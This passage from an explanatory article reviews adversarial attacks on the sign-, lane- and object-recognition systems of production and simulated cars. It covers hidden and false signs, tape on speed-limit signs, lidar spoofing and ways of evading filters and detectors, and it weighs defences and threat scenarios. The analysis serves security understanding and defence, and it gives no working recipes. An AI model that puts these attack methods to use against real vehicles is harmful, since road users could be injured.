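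The researchers designed each attack to hide either a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They made every pattern twice, once with YOLO v5 as the substitute network and once with Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. Testing six patterns against each of these five functions gave 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times and watched the display. The attack succeeded if the display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

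Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still read the altered speed limit signs correctly.

The transfer rates reported in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, and had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper, but it failed every test here. RP2, with a reported rate of 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes.

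The tests have several limits. Three failures in a row don't prove that an attack never works, since one that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times running about once in twenty. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much stronger evidence than any single result. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model. The display shows only the sign-reading system's output, and nobody tested whether a car would have braked.

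The cars drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the car park roof where the tests took place. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slower approach gave the cars about six times as many frames in which to recognise the sign, so hiding a sign might be easier on a real road.

### How long a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs they had detected. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, in every run and after every waiting time. A tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars apparently kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

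Memory changes what each kind of attack has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, because a single clear view is enough for the car to store it. To make a false sign appear, the attack needs only one success. If the car has m separate chances to see the sign, and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities f₁ to fₘ, then

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

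P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph can read a sign from 30 metres away and needs a quarter of a second to store it. The sign is in range for about 2.2 seconds, which gives the car nine chances to store it. If an attack succeeds half the time at each chance, the probability that it hides a real sign throughout is 0.5⁹, or 0.2 per cent, and the probability that it makes a false sign appear at least once is 99.8 per cent. The table gives both probabilities, in per cent, for other success rates.

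| Success at each chance | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 61.3 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| 90 | 38.7 | over 99.9 |
| 99 | 91.4 | over 99.9 |

The calculation assumes that the nine chances are independent, but they probably aren't. Every view involves the same sign, light and network, so an attack that fails at one moment is likely to fail at the next. If the nine outcomes always agreed, both attacks would succeed half the time and memory would make no difference. Real cases should fall in between. The quarter of a second is also just an illustration, since the tests showed only that one second is enough.

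A slower car would have more chances to recognise the sign, about 54 over the same 30 metres at 5 mph. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success each time would then hide the sign throughout in 0.3 per cent of approaches, compared with 38.7 per cent at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to success rates they had measured outdoors on research detectors, averaging over a range of speeds and storage times. RP2 hid a stop sign from its own target network in 56.8 per cent of frames, but its estimated success rate with memory was 6.6 per cent. It hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that low rate reduces the estimate because the formula multiplies the rates for each stretch of road. Frame by frame, SIB's hiding version did about three times as well as its false sign, but with memory the hiding version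 had an estimated success rate of 45.1 per cent and the false sign 87.6 per cent.

These estimates cover what the display would show, not whether the car could stop. If a car travelling at 30 mph first recognises a stop sign from 8 metres away, the attack counts as a failure because the car displays the sign in time, but the car will still cross the line. The formula can therefore make hiding attacks on stop signs look less dangerous than they are.

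Memory does not fully explain the results on the car park roof either. The car without memory recognised stop signs, and all six patterns failed against it. The only car that any attack fooled had memory. Many of the patterns may not have transferred to the cars' networks.

### False signs on production cars

If memory favours false signs, attacks that use them should succeed more often than attacks that hide real ones. Ma and colleagues tested false signs in 2025 with their posters, designed to pass for street art or advertising. They drove two production cars from leading brands past posters meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car made ten passes per scenario, with the poster either in front of it or off to the side. Between runs, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared.

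The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs, far above the 6.67 per cent for hidden signs. This fits the prediction based on memory, but the patterns, the test sites and possibly the cars also differed, so memory may not explain the whole gap. All the runs took place on a sunny afternoon. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would also let their stop-sign poster succeed at night, when the detector recognised it less often, but they didn't test this on a car.

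An experimenter in the back seat judged success from the display, as in the tests on the roof. A car that obeyed a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, but the test doesn't show that either car would have slowed down.

In Ma and colleagues' simulator tests, the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older designs. They attribute the difference to detection range. In outdoor video, a detector recognised their poster from 30 metres away but an older one only from about 15, which left the car too little time to react. A false sign therefore has to be recognised early enough for the car to react, though it doesn't have to keep fooling the detector until the car reaches it.

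Other simulated tests also suggest that it is easier to make a car stop than to make it do something else. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that attacks causing an unwarranted stop often work on several driving agents, while those with other goals need more tailoring to each agent.

### Earlier tests on single cars

Before these comparisons, the evidence from production vehicles came from demonstrations on one or two cars. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a car past altered speed limit signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. They had no access to the car's sign-reading network. About 40 per cent of the signs they printed fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

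The 40 per cent figure comes from a heavily selected group of designs. Morgulis and colleagues began with about 1,500, showed them on a television to a camera connected to another network, and kept about 100 that fooled that network from more than 90 per cent of viewpoints. They then chose by eye which to print. An attacker could do the same, so the selection doesn't make the result unrealistic, but 40 per cent is not the success rate of an average design. They also counted it as a success when the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They recorded the system's output from the car's internal data network, not how the car drove.

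The altered signs in that test changed one speed limit into another, so the formulas for hidden and false signs don't apply directly. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of memory on such an attack depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one.

Two other demonstrations did change how a car drove. The first is in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), in which researchers at the security company McAfee tested two Tesla models from 2016 with a camera system from Mobileye. They started with computed stickers on a 35 mph sign and removed them one by one, until only a short strip of black tape on the 3 was left. The camera read the sign as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car adopted that limit and began to accelerate. The driver braked well before it reached 85.

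The tape is visible, but many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it. The final version was a simple mark that makes a 3 look more like an 8, which suggests that an attacker may not need a gradient. The finding applied to an old system. In very limited testing, McAfee saw no such error in a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, and it called the work "highly academic at this time". Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016.

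In the second demonstration, described in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a Tesla Model S that was steering itself mistook a few small stickers on the ground at a junction for the continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming one. Hiding a real lane line was much harder and required patches so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would help it detect faint lines but also make it detect lines that weren't there. Here too, creating a false object was easier than hiding a real one, but probably because of the training data rather than memory.

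According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla replied that the scenario was not "realistic" and that it expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise the lanes. The driver in McAfee's test did step in, but knew what was about to happen. Neither demonstration measured how quickly an unsuspecting driver would react, and a car without a driver would have to correct the error itself.

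## What defences achieve

Carmakers can train a network to withstand attacks, filter or inspect the images that reach it, or give the car other ways to notice a mistake. The argument's last premise is that none of these defences prevents a dangerous attack. Each defence works against different attacks, so the premise could be false for faint perturbations and still true for stickers.

### What "robust" means

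A network f is robust on an image X with the correct label y, within a budget ε, if

f(X + δ) = y for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the network labels every permitted version correctly. With a max-norm budget of 4, each of the 268,203 pixel values in an Inception v3 input can take up to nine settings, so a photograph has up to 9^268,203 permitted versions. If the network mislabels even one of them, it is not robust on that photograph.

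Nobody can check them all, so researchers approach robust accuracy from two sides. Accuracy under attack gives an upper limit, and a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change gives a lower one, called certified accuracy. Images that the network gets wrong from the start count as failures throughout, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under one attack ≤ accuracy on unaltered images

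These figures can differ greatly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested face recognition networks with AutoAttack and a budget of about 8. An ordinary network labelled 95.8 per cent of unaltered faces correctly and none under attack. Another network, trained with a method meant to keep its training photographs private, still labelled 88.8 per cent correctly under Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack. On that test alone, it would have seemed robust. But one of the white-box parts reduced its accuracy to 0.9 per cent, and it mislabelled every face under at least one of the four parts.

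### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on photographs as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each photograph:

minimise over θ: the sum over all (X, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(X + δ, y; θ) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate the answer with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD):

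1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands.
3. Keep the original labels, and compute how the loss on the altered photographs depends on the weights.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, then take the next batch.

Adversarial training changes the model's weights after every batch, so old perturbations become less effective and new ones have to be computed. Three steps of PGD add three runs of back-propagation to the usual one, so training takes about four times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times the computation of standard training.

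They reduced the computation needed by doing most of the training on photographs shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, followed by a short phase at full size with a stronger attack. This let them train a billion-parameter network on about 1.3 billion captioned images. They estimate that the same training without these shortcuts would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

The table compares their network with three others on ImageNet. The figures for the best ordinary network and for Swin-L, which led RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, come from *VanillaBench* (July 2026). That ranking included no network newer than 2024. The last column gives the percentage of correct labels under AutoAttack, except for Inception v3. Its figure comes from the iterative least-likely-class method and is therefore an upper limit.

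| Network | Unaltered photographs | Attacked, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 78.3 | at most 5.5 |
| Best ordinary network (2022) | 91.0 | not reported |
| Swin-L, adversarial training (2024) | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| ViT-g, adversarial training (2024) | 83.9 | 71.0 |

Adversarial training therefore works against the attack in the school bus picture, at least at this budget. An attacker who could fool Inception v3 on nearly every photograph would fail on most photographs against ViT-g, the network that Wang and colleagues trained.

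The defences reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Swin-L mislabels 21.2 per cent of them, the same share as Inception v3 did in 2015 with a single view of each. Part of Swin-L's gap to the best ordinary network comes from differences in design and training data. *VanillaBench* compared each of the 30 ranked ImageNet networks with an ordinary network of the same design and found an average accuracy gap of 8.5 percentage points.

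Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Even if the best ordinary network fails on every attacked image, it makes more mistakes overall than ViT-g only when attackers have altered more than about one image in eleven. Attacks on real roads are surely much rarer than that. But an attacker can choose the place and the wrong label, so one attacked image could do more harm than many random mistakes.

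The protection also weakens outside the limit used in training. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-g only against max-norm perturbations, then tested it against perturbations whose absolute changes summed to at most 75, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent. Under that limit, a sticker that changes every colour value it covers by 200 on the usual 0-to-255 scale can cover only about 32 pixels, a square less than six pixels wide.

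A robust network doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four networks that had been adversarially trained with a budget of 4. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a garbage truck or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, while each network did no better than chance on the pictures made to produce a disagreement between it and another network. Such disagreements are not typical, because the pictures were chosen to cause them.

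### Guarantees by majority vote

Adversarial training offers no proof, because PGD may have missed the worst perturbation. Randomised smoothing gives one, by replacing a network's answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add separate random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value.
2. Let the network label each copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

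Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote gives the same label after any perturbation whose Euclidean norm is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 1.16, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small shift cannot change a distribution much. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes stay the same.

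The worst case is the flat boundary from the argument about high dimensions, with the perturbation directed straight at it. For p = 0.99, a perturbation of length r leaves the winning label with a share Φ(2.33 − r/σ) of the vote, which falls to one half at r = 2.33σ. No other arrangement of the errors loses votes faster, so the radius holds for any network and any attack. Yan and Yin also prove that vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation, some network with the same vote shares would change its answer.

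In practice p is estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Even a unanimous vote then proves only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. More noise raises that limit but makes the picture harder to recognise. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that one system in the paper's comparison labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

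| Radius | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |

The zero appears because no certified radius can exceed 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Sun and colleagues' own method uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. It certified 48.0 per cent at radius 1.0 and 17.0 per cent at radius 2.0, so it avoids the sudden drop but doesn't beat the best fixed noise level at either radius.

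A radius of 1.0 is tiny. On the scale from 0 to 255, it is a Euclidean norm of 255, which is about half a step per pixel value when spread evenly over an image of Inception v3's input size. Changing every value by 4 gives a norm of about 2,070, about eight times the guaranteed radius.

Stickers fall even further outside the guarantee. Changing all three colour values of a single pixel by 200 gives a norm of 346, which already exceeds the radius. Even a radius of 2.0 covers only two such pixels. The vote may still be right about a stop sign with a sticker on it, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

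Computation is another obstacle for a car. According to *RRISE* (2026), the usual procedure uses up to 100,000 copies of each image, and certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics card, or nearly two minutes per photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is almost ten times faster. A car could skip the certificate and just take the vote, which needs far fewer copies. But with 100 copies per frame and 20 frames a second, the network would still have to label 2,000 images a second for each camera.

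### Filters and detectors

Blur, noise and compression destroyed many of the perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues tested, which suggests a simple defence of cleaning every image before the network processes it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses dithering, an old printing technique that reduces the number of colour levels and passes each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels.

The test task was to find photographs of the same building, with attacks limited to a perturbation budget of 3. The strongest attack cut the retrieval score to nearly zero. For the largest network tested, dithering restored the score to 88.9 per cent, about the same as for dithered photographs that had not been attacked. But this attack was "oblivious", meaning that the attacker computed the perturbation without accounting for dithering.

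An attacker who knows about a filter h will attack it and the network f together by raising the loss of f(h(X)). Many filters let the gradient pass through, so the usual method still works. Rounding blocks the gradient, but the filtered image looks much like the original, so the attacker can apply the real filter in the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as expectation over transformation does for camera angles.

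Detectors, which raise an alarm when an image looks manipulated, have a similar weakness. The attacker adds a second term to the loss:

loss for the chosen wrong label + λ · (the detector's alarm score)

An attacker can look for an image that misleads the network without triggering the detector by lowering the sum of two losses, one for each goal. Meeting both conditions within the same limit on perturbation size is harder than misleading the network alone. But a detector that is itself a neural network can usually be fooled by small perturbations too, so the extra condition often adds little difficulty.

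Many published defences failed because their designers tested them only against existing attacks, whereas a real attacker would design an attack after learning about the defence. Some defences also made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the network's errors, so gradient attacks failed but other attacks still worked. According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on robustness, and it is unclear which approaches work and which only lead to overestimates of robustness. Adversarial training has held up better because it attacks the defended network at every training step.

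### AD² and its detector

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, studied both attacks and detection on complete driving systems. They ran TransFuser and InterFuser, another system that combines cameras with lidar, along a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The attacks altered only the camera images, and the attacker could neither see inside the driving systems nor query them:

- **Blur** imitated the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser.
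- **Ghost objects** were faint digital patterns, with a budget of 4 or 8, designed to make object detectors report things that weren't there.
- **Interference** imitated electromagnetic signals that put coloured strips across the picture.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5, and running a red light by 0.7. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.2. InterFuser broke no rules but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The table gives the scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

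| Attack | TransFuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
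| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Constant blur badly impaired both systems even though their lidar worked normally. TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck, and InterFuser covered only 9 per cent of the route. Sahu and colleagues note that a person would easily notice this blur. Ghost objects are closer to the perturbation in the school bus picture, and with a budget of 8 in every frame they caused TransFuser to collide five times.

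Most of the smaller differences in the table are probably noise. Each score appears to come from a single run, and one collision with a car lowers a perfect score to 60. InterFuser scored 100 in three of the attacked runs, higher than its score without an attack, and strong interference in every fourth frame left TransFuser's score at 100. Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's better results to its separate safety controller, which restricts what the driving network can do.

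The detector checks whether images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at the current moment and the one before, are consistent with each other. In a test on 4,450 samples from a route not used in training, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms. It is also small and fast, taking 0.16 milliseconds per check.

The perfect score covers only the three attacks that the detector was trained to recognise from labelled examples. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that looks for unusual images without labelled examples. It detected the blurred images but couldn't distinguish the other two attacks from normal driving, so either type of detector might miss a new kind of attack.

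They also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require sound waves or electromagnetic signals too precise to produce in practice. That seems reasonable for blur and interference, but it doesn't apply to ghost objects, where the attacker writes the pixel values directly and could include the detector in the loss.

False alarms matter as much as missed attacks, because a car checks so many images. The test produced no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17 per cent. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup system that parks the car, but they left this for later work. An attacker who only wanted to stop the car would then just need to set off the alarm.

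### Other sensors, earlier frames and maps

A car can also compare what a camera network reports with other evidence. The table shows which attacks each comparison could expose in principle.

| Attack | Another type of sensor | Earlier frames | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation in one camera frame | Yes, for solid objects | Yes | Yes, for signs and lanes |
| Pattern that hides a car from the camera | Yes | No | No |
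| Sticker that changes a speed limit | No | No | Yes |
| Poster that the camera reads as a stop sign | No | No | Yes |
| False car in the lidar data | Yes | If it appears suddenly | No |
| Object built to fool camera and lidar together | No | No | No |

Lidar and radar add little protection against altered signs because they measure position, shape and speed, and a speed limit sign has the same shape whichever number is on it.

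For solid objects, the benefit of using both a camera and lidar depends on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose an attack hides a vehicle from the camera half the time and from the lidar a tenth of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses the vehicle in 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, of cases. If it brakes only when both do, it misses the vehicle in 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent. If the attack instead creates false objects at the same rates, again independently, the car brakes for them in 55 per cent of cases under the first rule and 5 per cent under the second. The rule that better protects against hidden vehicles therefore causes more false braking.

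Many systems have no explicit rule for how much to trust each sensor. Instead, a single network combines the data and learns this for itself. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) made such a camera-lidar network miss real objects and report false ones by changing only the image. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) left the image unchanged and added a few points to the lidar data above a car, and the network no longer detected the car. In both cases the unaltered sensor supplied the right information, but the network failed to use it.

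Combining sensors stops some attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that existing methods of planting false objects in lidar data worked against lidar alone but could not disrupt systems that also used a camera. They then designed an attack that kept the data from the two sensors consistent. A camera shows a car's direction much better than its distance, so false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car match the image but still make the system misjudge where the car is. All eight perception systems they tested were significantly vulnerable.

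An attacker can also target both sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) points out that combining sensors protects a car only if nobody attacks all of them together. It describes a 3D-printed object with a shape optimised to escape detection by both the camera and the lidar, so that the car drives into it. The two sensors' failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying their probabilities, as in the 5 per cent figure above, underestimates the risk. Radar might still detect the object, but there is less research on combinations that include radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports what it calls the first systematic evaluation, which tests five algorithms against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks.

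Comparing each frame with earlier ones, as a tracker does, removes brief errors. It works poorly against a sticker or poster, which stays in place and can cause the same mistake in frame after frame. A car's memory for signs can also make a false sign more effective. Hallyburton and colleagues kept their false lidar points consistent over time, which corrupted the tracker and affected how the vehicle drove.

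Maps are the most promising check on signs. A detailed map that records a stop sign at a junction can reveal that the camera has missed it, and the map will have no entry for a poster that resembles a stop sign. But roads change. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) used more than nine months of driving by an autonomous fleet to build a dataset for detecting outdated maps. Real changes were so rare that they trained their models largely on artificially altered maps, though the models also worked on real changes.

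Comparing camera detections with a stored map was intended to keep the map current, not to catch attackers, and a disagreement looks much the same in both cases. A car that always trusts the map will ignore a new stop sign, but the map is no defence if the car always trusts the camera. Stopping whenever either one shows a stop sign is safer at junctions, but a poster that makes the camera detect a false stop sign would then still stop the car. Maps also don't show pedestrians or other vehicles, and a false roadworks speed limit would raise no suspicion because many real ones are missing from the map too.

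## When a weakness amounts to a threat

All five premises could be true without anyone attacking a car. A weakness becomes a threat when an attacker can reach it, has a reason to exploit it, and would achieve something worth the effort. The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines a threat more broadly, as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident". It defines "risk" as the potential that a threat exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. Adversarial examples easily meet its definition of a threat, but whether they are an "immediate threat", as Dede and colleagues wrote, depends on the attacker.

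### Access, motive and effect

Anyone can reach a sign beside a public road, and an attacker doesn't even have to touch it. Dede and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a portable projector on a drone to display a false traffic sign, which a Mobileye camera system read as real. Learning about the target car's vision system is harder. In their outline of a sign attack, the attacker first studies the car's cameras and classifier, then tries out patterns and tests them physically. On production cars, patterns meant to hide a sign mostly failed, but false signs nearly always appeared on the car's display.

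The attacker's motive is the least studied part of the threat. To cause a crash, an attacker must make the car err, for example by running a stop sign, when another vehicle or a pedestrian is in its way. Stopping a driverless car, as a protest, a prank or the start of a robbery, is easier, since a false stop sign may be enough. The attacks that work best on production cars therefore better suit the less destructive motives, though a sudden stop on a fast road could also kill someone.

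### The ENISA and JRC scenarios

Dede and colleagues wrote and rated five hypothetical attack scenarios. The table shows their ratings for four. "Cascade effect" is how far the harm could spread to other vehicles.

| Scenario | Impact | Ease of detection | Cascade effect | Recovery effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or road markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low | Medium |
| Tampering inside the vehicle's network | High | Difficult | High | High |
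| Poisoned training data | High | Easy to difficult | Medium | High |
| Malicious software update | High to crucial | Medium | High | Medium to high |

These ratings don't cover motive or likelihood, so they describe how bad an attack would be if it happened.

Altered signs get a low cascade rating because they affect only the cars that pass them. Road workers can also restore a sign within hours once somebody notices the problem. The impact can still be serious. Dede and colleagues think a misread marking could kill a driver, passenger or pedestrian.

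In the network scenario, the attacker uses the internet to exploit a flaw in the head unit, the computer that runs the dashboard display. The attacker then enters the car's internal network and changes the description of the surroundings that perception passes to planning. The attacker uses an adversarial attack on the planning model to find small changes that are hard to detect but make the car behave wrongly, for example by accelerating at a stop sign. The attacker could automate the break-in and repeat it on vulnerable cars in many countries.

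In this scenario, as in the school bus picture, the attacker changes numbers directly instead of altering an object, though the numbers here are not pixel values. The high cascade rating comes from the flaw in the head unit, not from the adversarial example. An intruder with that much access might be able to send false commands without attacking a model at all, and the perturbation mainly helps the intruder avoid detection. Dede and colleagues therefore list ordinary cybersecurity as the first countermeasure.

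In the poisoning scenario, the attacker uses a sign that is shaped like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Cars stop for it and report an anomaly, and a human reviewer teaches the model to ignore such signs. The attacker repeats this with several cars until a software update includes what the model learned. Updated cars then drive through a real stop sign if a sticker turns its T into an H. Dede and colleagues rate the cascade effect as medium even though they expect the update to affect the whole fleet, perhaps because the attacker still has to alter each sign by hand.

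A rough calculation shows why the cascade rating matters. If an attacker alters s signs, c vulnerable cars pass each sign per day, the signs stay up for t days, and each passing car makes a dangerous mistake with probability p, then the expected number of dangerous mistakes is

N = s · c · t · p

In an invented example, if 20 driverless cars a day pass one altered sign for 10 days, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the expected number of failures, N, is 10. An intruder who reached 3,000 cars over the internet, with the same probability for each, would cause an expected 150 failures without visiting a road. But N for the sign grows in proportion to c, the number of driverless cars passing each day, so ten times as many cars would raise it to 100.

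### Cheaper sabotage and ordinary mistakes

The risk may be small, partly because simpler sabotage already works. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign, which endangers human drivers as well as driverless cars. An adversarial pattern is more useful to someone who wants to affect only automated cars, or who needs the sign to look normal for weeks.

Another reason is that cars make dangerous mistakes without an attacker. For example, a US investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, concerns its cars driving around stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In December 2025, CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents that school year in which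 a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had opened its inquiry in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. The company updated the software by 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. The formal recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

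According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the school district wrote that five of the incidents happened after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the final update, but that can't explain two later incidents, on 12 and 14 January 2026.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the first of these. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four before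 the Waymo car and one after. Nobody crashed. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

This error had little in common with the guacamole picture. The car stopped, and the question it sent suggests that its system had at least tentatively recognized the bus. The mistake came later, when a human assistant answered incorrectly. This should discourage anyone who hopes that human review will catch adversarial examples, because the assistant misjudged a real, unaltered bus.

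The case supports the claim that ordinary failures are a serious problem now. It is weaker evidence that they outnumber attacks, because attacks are harder to count. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, and the district reports violations, but no comparable system checks for altered signs. The 20 incidents also don't give an error rate, because the number of times Waymo cars stopped correctly is not included.

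Ordinary failures don't make attacks less likely either. An attacker who learns that a particular car drives past stopped school buses, or misreads some kind of sign, can arrange that situation without computing a perturbation. This is a road version of the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues described.

### Many cars with the same software

The reason to take the threat seriously is that cars of one model share their software. A pattern that fools one driverless car will probably fool others with the same network, whereas human drivers judge a confusing sign independently, and most may get it right. The tests on production cars are consistent with this, since each pattern meant to hide a sign either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. An attacker could therefore buy or hire one car, test patterns on it in private, and use the best pattern against other cars of the same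 model.

Because the 3,067 recalled Waymo cars shared software, they all needed the same correction, but the company could also send it to all of them. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the Atlanta incident. Correcting for an adversarial pattern might take longer, because engineers would first have to recognise that somebody had caused the errors on purpose, and an attacker could respond to the update with a new pattern.

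Driverless cars, like the empty Waymo car in Austin, also lack a human driver who can intervene. The driver in McAfee's speed limit test braked before the car reached 85 mph, and Tesla responded to the lane sticker test by saying that a driver should take over.

How quickly the exposure grows depends on how many such cars reach the road. Dede and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all the evidence came from theory and controlled experiments, but they expected that wider deployment could "quickly change this picture". Forecasts of wider deployment have a poor record. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that predictions of widespread automated driving made a decade earlier did not come true.

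### How a real attack would come to light

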